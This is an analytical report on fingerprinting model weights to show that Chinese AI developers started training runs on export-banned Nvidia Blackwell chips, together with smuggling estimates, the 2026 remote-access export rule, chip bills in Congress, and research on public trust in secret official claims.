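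The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hoppers. These matches are weaker evidence than the Blackwell ones, because a developer could imitate a Hopper's layout to hide its Blackwells, while a Chinese developer has no obvious reason to imitate a Blackwell.

### Reworking the chip count

DePue estimated the number of operations in each training run with a standard formula, about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token (a word or part of one), and the 6 covers the arithmetic of making a prediction and then correcting the weights. DePue divided the total by 35% of the chips' rated speed.

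DeepSeek-V3 is a useful check because DeepSeek disclosed the chips it used. Its technical report lists 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2,048 H800 chips. An H800 is rated at about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision usually quoted for training.

- Operations needed: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴
- Operations per chip per second: 0.35 × 989 trillion ≈ 3.46 × 10¹⁴
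- Total chip time: about 9.5 billion seconds, or 2.64 million chip-hours

The number of chips this implies depends on how long the run lasted. A six-week run would need about 2,620 chips, an eight-week run 1,960 and a three-month run 1,210. DePue's range of 2,000 to 2,500 fits a run of 44 to 55 days. DeepSeek disclosed about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. For a 54-day run, the formula gives about 2,030 chips, which is within 1% of the disclosed number.

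The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Working backwards from DeepSeek's disclosure gives a utilisation of 34.6%, so if DePue chose 35% with V3 in mind, the check could hardly have failed. The check also used a run length that DeepSeek had published, while for the newer models DePue had to assume six to eight weeks for V4-Flash and two to three months for the others. Halving the run length doubles the estimated number of chips.

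The published totals also vary. DePue's best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, but Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports around 12,000, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. DePue seems to have revised the figures. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the researchers said they were not confident in the estimates. The identification of the chips doesn't depend on these estimates.

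### Limits, replication and replies

A result of 1,385 sigma rules out chance but not other causes. The main alternative is AMD's MI300X, which normally has 304 active units. DePue took a real MI300X, left only 148 or 152 units active, and reproduced the same layouts. For V4-Flash, he could tell Nvidia chips from AMD chips because they round some results differently. Of 377 surviving values on which they disagreed, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not do this for the other five models, but he thinks AMD is very unlikely because a developer would have had to disable units on every chip in the same odd way. AMD's chip also needs a licence for China, so using it would not show that a developer had used only permitted hardware.

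The method identifies the chip that produced a model's starting values, which may differ from the chips that trained it. A developer could create the values on a few Blackwells and then train on Hoppers, though it has little reason to, since the machines that begin a run normally continue it. One model can also combine hardware. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code comes from Hopper-era weights, but a small part matches a B200 or B300.

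DePue says his findings don't establish where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone broke an export rule. Starting values look the same whether they were generated in Johor or Inner Mongolia. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, mentions remote access as an explanation that need not involve a violation.

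Independent checking was still limited in mid-November. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, relays DePue's claim that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results. DePue did not name them, and both companies compete with the developers of the tested models. Soha also cites an analysis of 14 November, which found that the public code covered five sets of weights but not V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips. Kasanmascheff writes that DePue was offering his scripts and test outputs to reviewers on request, so DePue may have published only part of the material.

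Doubts about this evidence are much easier to resolve than doubts about an anonymous official, because a sceptic can download V4-Flash, rent a B300 and see whether the rows match. The Vanguard USA found no comment from the four developers in the coverage it reviewed. DeepSeek or Moonshot could answer DePue by publishing the seed and the hardware records from the start of a run.

### Beside the officials' claims

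DePue's results support some of what American officials had said about DeepSeek and Moonshot, and leave the most serious allegations where they were.

| Official claim | What the weights add | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s (June 2025) | V3 started on a Hopper | H100s, H200s and H800s leave the same trace |
| DeepSeek trained its next model on Blackwells (February 2026) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro started on Blackwells | Whether Blackwells also did the training |
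| Those chips were "likely" in Inner Mongolia | Nothing | Location |
| DeepSeek would remove technical indicators | V4-Flash and V4-Pro kept this one | Why DePue found no trace in V4.1-Flash |
| Moonshot acquired GB300 servers (July 2026) | K3 started on a GB200 or GB300 | Which of the two, and who owned it |
| Moonshot accessed GB300s in Thailand | Nothing about Thailand | Location and terms of access |
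| Moonshot "likely" used GB300s for training | Consistent with K3 | Whether the same chips did the training |

The first row matters to Nvidia, which had insisted that DeepSeek used H800s and no H100s. DePue's method can't say who was right.

Outside evidence strengthens the February claim most. TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described the model as due for imminent release, which points to V4. DeepSeek did not publish V4 until April, so the official can't have got the claim from its public weights. Two separate kinds of information therefore led to the same chip generation. The accusation against Moonshot is less clearly independent, because Kratsios made it a week after K3 came out, and a capable agency might have analysed the weights by then if they were already public.

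The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips, but DeepSeek did not remove this one for V4. Perhaps its engineers did not know it was there. The lack of a trace in V4.1-Flash could mean that they had learned about it, or only that they had changed their software.

### Contracts, tenders and other paper

A rental contract might show who paid for a chip and where it was, which model weights can't. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported on documents showing Moonshot renting servers, which Moonshot disputed. A complete contract would name the parties and probably the chip type, data centre and dates, all of which are missing from DePue's analysis. The dates could also be checked against other evidence, since a lease that began after K3 finished training could not explain K3's trace.

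Documents can mislead in ways that model weights don't. A price quotation or an unsigned draft can look like a completed deal, and brokers sometimes use a well-known company's name to impress a supplier. CNBC's sources described Moonshot's search for Blackwells in Europe but did not say that the company had reached a deal, and papers from such talks could easily mislead a reader. Documents are also easy to forge. A supplier in a payment dispute, a rival or an intelligence service might pass a reporter a false contract, or a real one with a page missing. A reporter can reduce the risk by getting copies from both sides and checking them against bank payments and the data centre's records. Even a genuine lease would not prove a violation, because for most of this period Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad lawfully.

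Procurement records are harder to plant, since many are on Chinese government websites, but they are easy to misread. In April 2024 Reuters used tender documents to show that ten Chinese organisations had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips after the November 2023 rules. Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available before the restrictions, so the sellers may have had old stock. Tenders and approvals for future projects are even weaker evidence. In July 2025 Bloomberg found Chinese plans for data centres with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, while two former senior Biden officials estimated that the country had about 25,000. A company may list chips it can't get because a better specification attracts subsidies.

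The State Department official's count of DeepSeek's appearances in Chinese military procurement has a similar weakness. DeepSeek gives its models away, so a tender that names one may involve a contractor that downloaded it without dealing with the company. A more useful count would separate contracts with DeepSeek from contracts that mention its software.

Developers also disclose evidence themselves. Gupta (2024) used the code and notes that Tencent published with its Hunyuan-Large model as evidence of how the company had trained it. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reconstructed the early chip holdings of High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, from interviews in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, described growing from one chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Founders have reasons to exaggerate their chip holdings to recruits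 and, since the export controls, to understate them to others.

Companies are less guarded in job advertisements. *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), by the nonprofit research organisation Epoch AI, found signs that ByteDance was looking into other kinds of chips, and a claim by Zhipu that it had trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. Epoch acknowledges that the postings don't show how much computing power a company has or how it uses it.

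### Taking chips apart, and finding them online

A laboratory can cut open a chip and identify who made it. TechInsights' *nVIDIA Blackwell GB100/GB102 Digital Floorplan Analysis* offers customers details of the chip's manufacturing process, factory, critical dimensions and memory layout. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a chip made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order reportedly matched the chip. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

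That teardown worked because the question was who had made the chip. The maker of a smuggled Blackwell is already known, so the useful fact is its serial number, which Nvidia could match to a sale. The hair-dryer video suggests that smugglers know this too. A laboratory can also identify a chip correctly without being able to check where it came from. A trader could supply a chip from Singapore and claim that it came from a server in Shenzhen.

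Servers that are visible on the internet give better evidence of location. The Vanguard USA has reported finding B300 chips exposed on China Telecom's network. However, a server's owner controls the information the server gives about itself, and a machine in one country can appear on a network in another through a private connection. Several independent measurements, such as how long signals take to reach the machine from different cities, would make the location more credible.

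### Estimates of the whole trade

Think tanks have tried to estimate how many chips reach China unlawfully. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did so in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, cites a much larger estimate from Epoch AI, that roughly two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 after shippers disguised their destination.

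The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If 140,000 is about right, more than 1.8 million chips would have had to arrive in 2025 to reach two million. Fernholz also cites Epoch's estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips over the same two years. Two million is about seven times that, so most of the chips would have had to travel by other routes. The figures may count different things, since analysts often convert chips of different strengths into a common unit.

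Estimates in dollars are smaller than the figure of two million chips implies, since that many chips would cost about $60 billion at a rough price of $30,000 each. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that more than $3 billion in chips was smuggled through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* put the value of banned chips that had entered China in the few months since April 2025 at $1 billion. The two million figure is not settled without knowing what it counts.

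These estimates combine uncertain inputs, and the errors compound. An analyst might take import figures, subtract the chips that known data centres could hold, and call the rest smuggled. An analyst who missed one large data centre would then wrongly count thousands of lawfully installed chips as smuggled. Counting only publicised cases underestimates smuggling, because it leaves out successful smugglers.

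People with a financial stake can also influence the evidence. Sellers in Chinese markets advertise chips they don't have. In May 2026, Culper, a short-selling firm that profits when a company's shares fall, published a report arguing that much of Nvidia's revenue depended on Chinese demand. Culper's motive doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to check the underlying records. Nvidia had the opposite incentive. When reports of a black market circulated in 2025, its spokesperson said that the company supported only officially licensed products, and DigiTimes noted that the spokesperson had not addressed the scale of the trade.

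### Does outside evidence make confirmation cheaper?

Outside evidence should make it less risky for officials to confirm facts that outsiders have established. Before November 2026, an official who said that DeepSeek had used Blackwells raised the question of how the government knew. Officials can now cite V4-Flash's weights without revealing anything about informants or intercepts. A government laboratory could also repeat DePue's tests and publish the code, which would give the public something to examine without declassifying anything.

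This advantage doesn't extend to the facts that would show a violation. If Commerce confirmed that the chips were in Inner Mongolia, it could not cite the weights as its source, so DeepSeek would again start looking for the source. If officials endorsed DePue's findings on DeepSeek but ignored those on MiniMax, readers might also infer that they had separate information about DeepSeek and none about MiniMax. Officials could avoid this by endorsing or rerunning the whole analysis.

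China's government may resent an official accusation just as much when the proof comes from a nonprofit, though it will have more trouble claiming that there is no evidence. An agency that is mainly worried about a trade dispute will therefore still want to stay silent, but it will have a weaker case that it is protecting sources.

Outsiders who publish evidence can also harm government investigations, a risk they don't have to consider. DePue's publication showed Chinese developers that they could avoid leaving the same traces by generating the starting values in some other way, so the method may no longer work. If American agencies were already reading those traces in secret, they may have lost a source of evidence. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a possible successor. In its experiments, models were run in dozens of hardware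 and software set-ups, and the small numerical differences were consistent enough to identify which set-up had produced an output. The proposed use is monitoring data centres that inspectors don't trust, which would require access that nobody has in Inner Mongolia.

The weights that DePue examined will remain useful as evidence because DeepSeek can't recall or change the copies of V4-Flash that other people have downloaded. By contrast, a company that learns its warehouse is under surveillance can empty it overnight. DeepSeek can still change how it starts its next model.

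## How disclosures have affected policy

DePue's tests make it hard to doubt that DeepSeek started two of its 2026 models on Blackwell chips, but people who accept that can still disagree about what the United States should do. A disclosure may change people's beliefs, their arguments or government action, and can easily change one without the others. In the chip cases, disclosures have mostly given people new arguments for policies they probably already favoured. Government action changed most in November 2026, when a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive coincided with a change of power in Congress.

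### One report, opposite policies

After Reuters published the February 2026 claim about DeepSeek, two former Biden officials used it to argue against President Trump's decision to let Chinese firms buy a different chip, the H200. In the version that Telegraph India carried, Chris McGuire said the claim showed "why exporting any AI chips to China is so dangerous". He reasoned that because China's leading AI companies were breaking the export rules, they would also ignore a licence condition against helping the Chinese military. Saif Khan, who had directed technology and national security at the National Security Council, said that if Chinese companies relied on smuggled Blackwells, they must be very short of good Chinese chips, so H200s would be a "lifeline".

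Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, the White House AI czar at the time, wanted to sell. They argued that American chips discourage Huawei, which makes rival processors, from redoubling its efforts to catch up. To support a policy of selling, the argument needs four premises:

1. Chinese AI companies will buy American chips if they lawfully can.
2. Those purchases take orders from Huawei, which then has less money and less reason to improve.
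3. Without American competition, Chinese chipmakers will soon supply their home market and sell abroad.
4. A stronger Huawei would harm the United States more than Chinese companies' use of the H200 would.

Therefore, the United States should sell H200s to China.

If the February claim is true, it supports the first premise, because a company that goes to the trouble of using smuggled Nvidia chips evidently wants them. As Khan argues, it also counts somewhat against the third premise. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* defends the third premise. It repeats Sacks's complaint that Biden officials assumed China couldn't make enough chips to export, and adds that Chinese makers are rapidly increasing capacity. Both could be right, since DeepSeek's choice of chips for one model is only weak evidence about Huawei's output several years later.

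The disclosure has little bearing on the second premise, which depends on Beijing as well as on the buyers. Lawfare noted that China both approved and restricted imports of the chips Washington was debating. If Beijing limits purchases to protect Huawei, Huawei keeps the orders and the main benefit of selling disappears. The fourth premise compares two harms, and a report of smuggling doesn't measure either one.

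McGuire's argument also assumes that a company that smuggled chips would break the conditions on chips it bought legally, which the disclosure doesn't show. A company that smuggles chips because it can't buy them might obey the conditions once it can, since breaking them would put its supply at risk. Or it might break them because it has learned that Washington rarely punishes anyone. Inspections of licensed H200s in Chinese data centres would be better evidence, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling them.

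The February official did not estimate how many chips are smuggled into China, a number both sides needed. If smugglers bring in only a few thousand a year, licensed H200s would add a lot to China's computing power, as Khan fears, and take a lot of business from Huawei, as Sacks hopes. If smugglers bring in a million, Huawei already competes with Nvidia inside China, and licensed sales would change little for either. McGuire's worry about lawbreaking would then be stronger. An estimated range would have helped this debate more than the location in Inner Mongolia did.

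The accusation against Moonshot AI in July had a similar result. The White House threatened sanctions in response. Semafor's tech editor argued instead that you "can't stop software at the border" and that American companies should harden their defences. That argument addresses the claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model, but not the claim about GB300 servers, which are physical goods that customs officers can stop.

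### What followed each disclosure

A disclosure can't be the reason officials or legislators drafted a measure if they had already drafted it when the disclosure appeared, though it may have helped them finish. The case that a disclosure led to a measure is also weaker when the measure addresses something other than the disclosed facts, or when another event explains the timing equally well.

| Disclosure | What followed | Competing causes |
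|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, June 2025: an anonymous official alleges access to H100s and attempted evasion | No published listing a year later; Washington allowed more chip sales to China | Trade talks and China's control of rare earths |
| DeepSeek, 23 February 2026: an anonymous official alleges training on Blackwells | Still no published listing by June; H200 shipments stayed stalled | Licence conditions had already stalled the shipments; Trump visited Beijing in May |
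| Moonshot, 22 July 2026: Michael Kratsios alleges acquisition of and access to GB300s | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions; officials held preliminary talks on a listing | The distillation dispute; concern for US–China cooperation |
| Megaspeed, November 2026: press leaks, then a joint statement on the 17th | Remote-access rule in force on the 19th; Megaspeed's listing on the 23rd; three bills cleared for the defence package by early December | Earlier drafting; the Democrats' election victory; Jensen Huang's personal scandal |

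After the June 2025 disclosure, the administration loosened chip controls, which was probably the opposite of what the accusers wanted. In July it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China that it had restricted in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the deal over rare-earth magnets. In December Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. The public claim that DeepSeek was evading controls evidently mattered less than the trade talks, though it may have strengthened the case of the officials who later approved blacklisting DeepSeek in committee.

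Congress had begun work on smuggling before the official spoke. On 15 May 2025, Reuters (2025) reported that eight lawmakers from both parties had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to build location checks into AI chips before exporting them. The lawmakers cited reports that restricted chips were reaching China. Some of those reports came from journalists, so publicity probably did matter, though it did not come from the government.

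In February 2026 the most relevant decision was whether DeepSeek itself could buy H200s. The official declined to comment on how the claim about chips in Inner Mongolia would affect that decision. H200 shipments were already stalled and remained stalled. BIS's guidance of 31 May dealt with Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so it was probably not a response to the claim.

The threat against Moonshot seems to have gone no further for months. Moonshot was not among the seven companies that Commerce blacklisted in November, and Eastland's account of the planned restrictions in early December mentions no sanctions on it. Officials may have weighed the risk described in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). They may also have had weak proof, or seen little value in a listing, which would have affected Moonshot's lawful supply of Blackwells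 as little as DeepSeek's. Sanctions that cut the company off from banks would have hurt it more, but would have been harder to justify on the basis of a post on X.

### The remote-access rule

The November rule on renting computing power directly addresses the kind of access that Kratsios had described in Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security dated its announcement 15 November, filed the text for public inspection on the 16th, and put the rule into effect on the 19th.

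An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. That is about 222 B300s, 333 B200s or 758 H200s, and five racks of GB200s would exceed it. The threshold is low compared with what Chinese developers want. One source said Moonshot was looking for a cluster of 8,000 B200s in Europe, which would be 24 times the threshold. DePue's lowest best estimate for the models he tested, 500 chips for MiniMax-M3, would also exceed it.

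The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the rule addresses some obvious workarounds. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres that share computing resources or workloads, so a Chinese company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a training run across several data centres. Capacity rented through an intermediary also counts. If a foreign data centre that already has the chips starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the operator needs permission, even though the chips don't cross a border.

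The most important change for disclosure is that exporters have to do more of the investigating. To show that it didn't know of a forbidden use, an exporter must obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. BIS can also tell a company privately that a shipment poses an unacceptable risk. Officials who suspect a data centre therefore need to reveal much less than if they had to prove where its chips went.

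MeriTalk notes that the rule gives data centres already providing a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences, and exempts computing used only for qualifying commercial recommendation systems if the parties meet reporting requirements. The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil doesn't apply to chips for companies with American headquarters or parents, again subject to reporting. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the requirement also covers the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions among preapproved entities only. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the text.

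The Megaspeed scandal did not prompt the rule, although BIS announced the rule three days after Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. No agency writes a regulation like this in a week. The National Law Review calls it "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster writes that practitioners generally anticipated some of the revisions. Nvidia had already warned in July of "a material impact on our business" from a proposal on remote access, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Washington's joint statement on Megaspeed can't have prompted the rule either, because it came afterwards.

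The scandal may have determined when the rule came out and who won the argument over it. WilmerHale saw signs of a split between agencies over the rule, and Bessent, whose Treasury helped write it, had attacked Commerce on television two days before the announcement. Commerce was defending its handling of Megaspeed, which made it harder for the department to delay a rule that others had drafted. This is an inference from the sequence of events, and no department has confirmed it.

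The list of countries also suggests that the disclosures were not the only influence. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS cited diversion risks for all five. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear in the Megaspeed, Super Micro or Moonshot cases, but Brazil doesn't appear in any of them. Officials either had unpublished information about Brazil or expected smugglers to move there once the Asian routes closed.

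Singapore's government had publicly complained about Washington's silence, but it did not condemn the rule. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) quotes Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, who said the government was talking to affected companies and American officials about how to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses. She had also agreed with the US deputy secretary of state, Chris Landau, to keep communications open on the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations.

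### Congress and the defence bill

Three bills on chips were close to becoming law by early December 2026. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where advanced processors go and tell the government if they suspect prohibited users have them. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House and would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over rented computing power.

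A disclosure about smuggling did not prompt the AI Overwatch Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, the bill was introduced in December, the month Trump decided to allow H200 sales, and a House committee advanced it after the White House published its new rules for such chips. The committee vote in January was 42 to 2, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. That was about a month before anyone told Reuters about Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia.

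As introduced, the bill required Commerce to notify committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and let Congress block a licence by enacting a joint resolution in that time. This was weaker than talk of a congressional veto implied, because a joint resolution needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Congress would therefore rarely have stopped a sale that the president wanted.

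According to Eastland, the version headed for the defence bill contains a firmer measure. It would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. Trump has repeatedly said that he opposes selling Blackwells to China, so the sales ban would write his stated policy into law. The legislators had originally wanted to stop the H200 as well. If Eastland's description is complete, the February disclosure helped those who wanted to keep a restriction the president already accepted, while McGuire and Khan had used it to argue for a stricter one.

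The three measures are more likely to pass as part of the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last legislator to approve including them, Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill and the president had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns on AI safety, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. His work may make him optimistic, but he seems to have given the estimate before news of Scott's approval,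 which made passage more likely.

The bills' path shows how much has changed since 2025, when Nvidia, with White House backing, got Congress to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese ones could. Senator Jim Banks, who also sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, championed it. By then an official had accused DeepSeek of evading controls and the *New York Times* had published its suspicions about Megaspeed, but neither disclosure was enough to overcome Nvidia's lobbying.

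On 9 November 2026, Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for their bill, and Senator Pete Ricketts cited Megaspeed in calling for the Match Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Match Act covers machines that make chips, so it would not have stopped a Singaporean company from buying finished Nvidia servers. Ricketts had a better reason to want it, which was that China would otherwise learn to make its own chips.

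Beijing rejects the espionage allegations, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and dpa-AFX's *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) notes that Reuters could not independently verify the spying claims. Legislators did not wait for the allegations to be resolved, and suspicion had already made it politically risky for their colleagues to side with Nvidia.

The election explains the bills' progress at least as well as the scandal does. Democrats had just won both chambers, partly by opposing the AI industry and its data centres, according to *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Republicans who wanted a say in the wording had reason to settle before January. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, said he would fight to keep the measures in. Owen Tedford of the consultancy Beacon Research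 saw a clear increase in momentum after the scandal, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*, but an analyst watching Congress that week could hardly have separated the scandal's effect from the election's.

Accounts also differ over how much progress the bills had made beforehand. The Korea Times reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the defence bill already contained all three, after months of negotiation. On 23 November, Kasanmascheff described the export ban as still a proposed Senate amendment and wrote that the House version had nothing comparable. If The Korea Times was right, the scandal mainly protected provisions that Nvidia might otherwise have had removed. That protection would still matter, given what happened to the GAIN AI Act.

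Nvidia gave way on chip tracking, which it and other companies in an industry group had called untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for American audits. It also signalled that it might support limits on sales to adversaries. Trade groups still argue that mandatory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors, but Nvidia's announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible.

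### Unproved claims and trust

Each chip disclosure also affects whether people believe the next one. In the best-known case of lost trust, American and British leaders used intelligence in 2003 to argue that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. In August 2013 Britain published its intelligence committee's judgement that the Syrian government was highly likely to have carried out a chemical attack near Damascus. David Cameron, the prime minister, conceded to the House of Commons that Iraq had "poisoned" the well of public opinion, and he lost the vote on military action by 285 to 272. Members also doubted that strikes would work, so distrust over Iraq wasn't the only reason for the result. UN inspectors soon confirmed that someone had used sarin on a large scale, which suggests that some of the distrust was directed at an accurate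 report.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US government published intelligence unusually quickly. On 3 February officials said that Russia was planning to fake a video of a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, for evidence and reminded him of Iraq. Price replied, in effect, that the declassified information was the evidence. Lee's objection was fair, because a government can also declassify false reports.

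Three weeks later Russia invaded, and critics who had doubted the warning of an invasion had to admit that it was right. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, acknowledged that French analysts had thought an invasion too costly for Moscow. The video described in the other warning never appeared, which could mean that exposure stopped it or that the report was mistaken. Publishing the intelligence did not prevent the war. Officials credited it with helping allies agree quickly on sanctions, though an invasion on that scale would have united many of them anyway.

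Outsiders could test the Ukraine claim in two ways that they cannot test the chip claims. Commercial satellite companies published pictures of the Russian army near the border, so outsiders could check part of the claim beforehand, and events were bound to show within weeks or months whether the forecast was right. No such event will show people outside government who bought a rack of GB300s. The February claim about DeepSeek got its first strong outside support nine months later, and only for the type of chip.

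A calculation with invented numbers shows why unresolved claims are such a problem. Suppose a reader thinks officials are equally likely to be careful, with 95% of their claims true, or careless, with 60% true. The reader should then expect the first claim to be true with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60, or about 78%. After learning the outcome of one claim, the reader updates this estimate using Bayes' rule.

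| Outcome of the claim | Chance that officials are careful | Chance that their next claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever settles it | 50% | 78% |
| Outsiders confirm it | 61% | 81% |
| Outsiders refute it | 11% | 64% |

One refuted claim reduces trust far more than one confirmed claim restores it. In this example, the reader needs five confirmed claims to recover from one refutation. Claims that nobody can check do not restore any trust, even when they are true, so a government that keeps making them risks losing trust through an error and gains little from being right.

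The model treats officials as a single group, but readers may judge them individually. Readers can credit or blame Kratsios personally, but not the anonymous source of the February 2026 claim. If bank records and serial numbers later showed that Moonshot had bought GB300 servers, readers would have reason to take Kratsios's next accusation more seriously.

### Experiments on secret information

People do not always demand proof of secret claims, and may even find secrecy reassuring. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), by the psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, reports three experiments. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when they recommended foreign policies. In the second, participants thought better of government documents when the experimenters described them as secret, so the label alone changed their assessment.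 In the third, participants judged other people's decisions more favourably if those decisions rested on secret information.

That would help to explain why an assertion without evidence sometimes works. A reader who learns that an official has secret reasons for saying Blackwells are in Inner Mongolia may assume the reasons are good. However, the participants had no rival expert telling them the information was false, whereas readers of Kratsios's accusation soon did.

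Other experiments have tested the effect of correcting an official claim. For *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 students a mock news story about President Bush's statements on Iraq's weapons. Some versions added that American inspectors had concluded Iraq had no stockpiles. Conservative students who read the correction were more likely than those who didn't to say that Iraq had possessed the weapons. This result became known as the "backfire effect".

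The finding that corrections can backfire has not held up well. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found that people generally moved towards the facts, even on subjects that divided the parties. Their evidence is much stronger than that of the earlier study, which split 130 students by ideology and by version of the story, leaving very small groups to compare. Their results suggest that if officials retracted a false claim about a Chinese company's chips, most readers would probably accept the correction.

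None of these experiments concerned export controls. They also tested members of the public, while the people who decide on chip licences and defence bills have staff, classified briefings and donors. A senator told that the February claim was wrong would probably accept the correction, but could still vote for the Chip Security Act because of the Super Micro charges.
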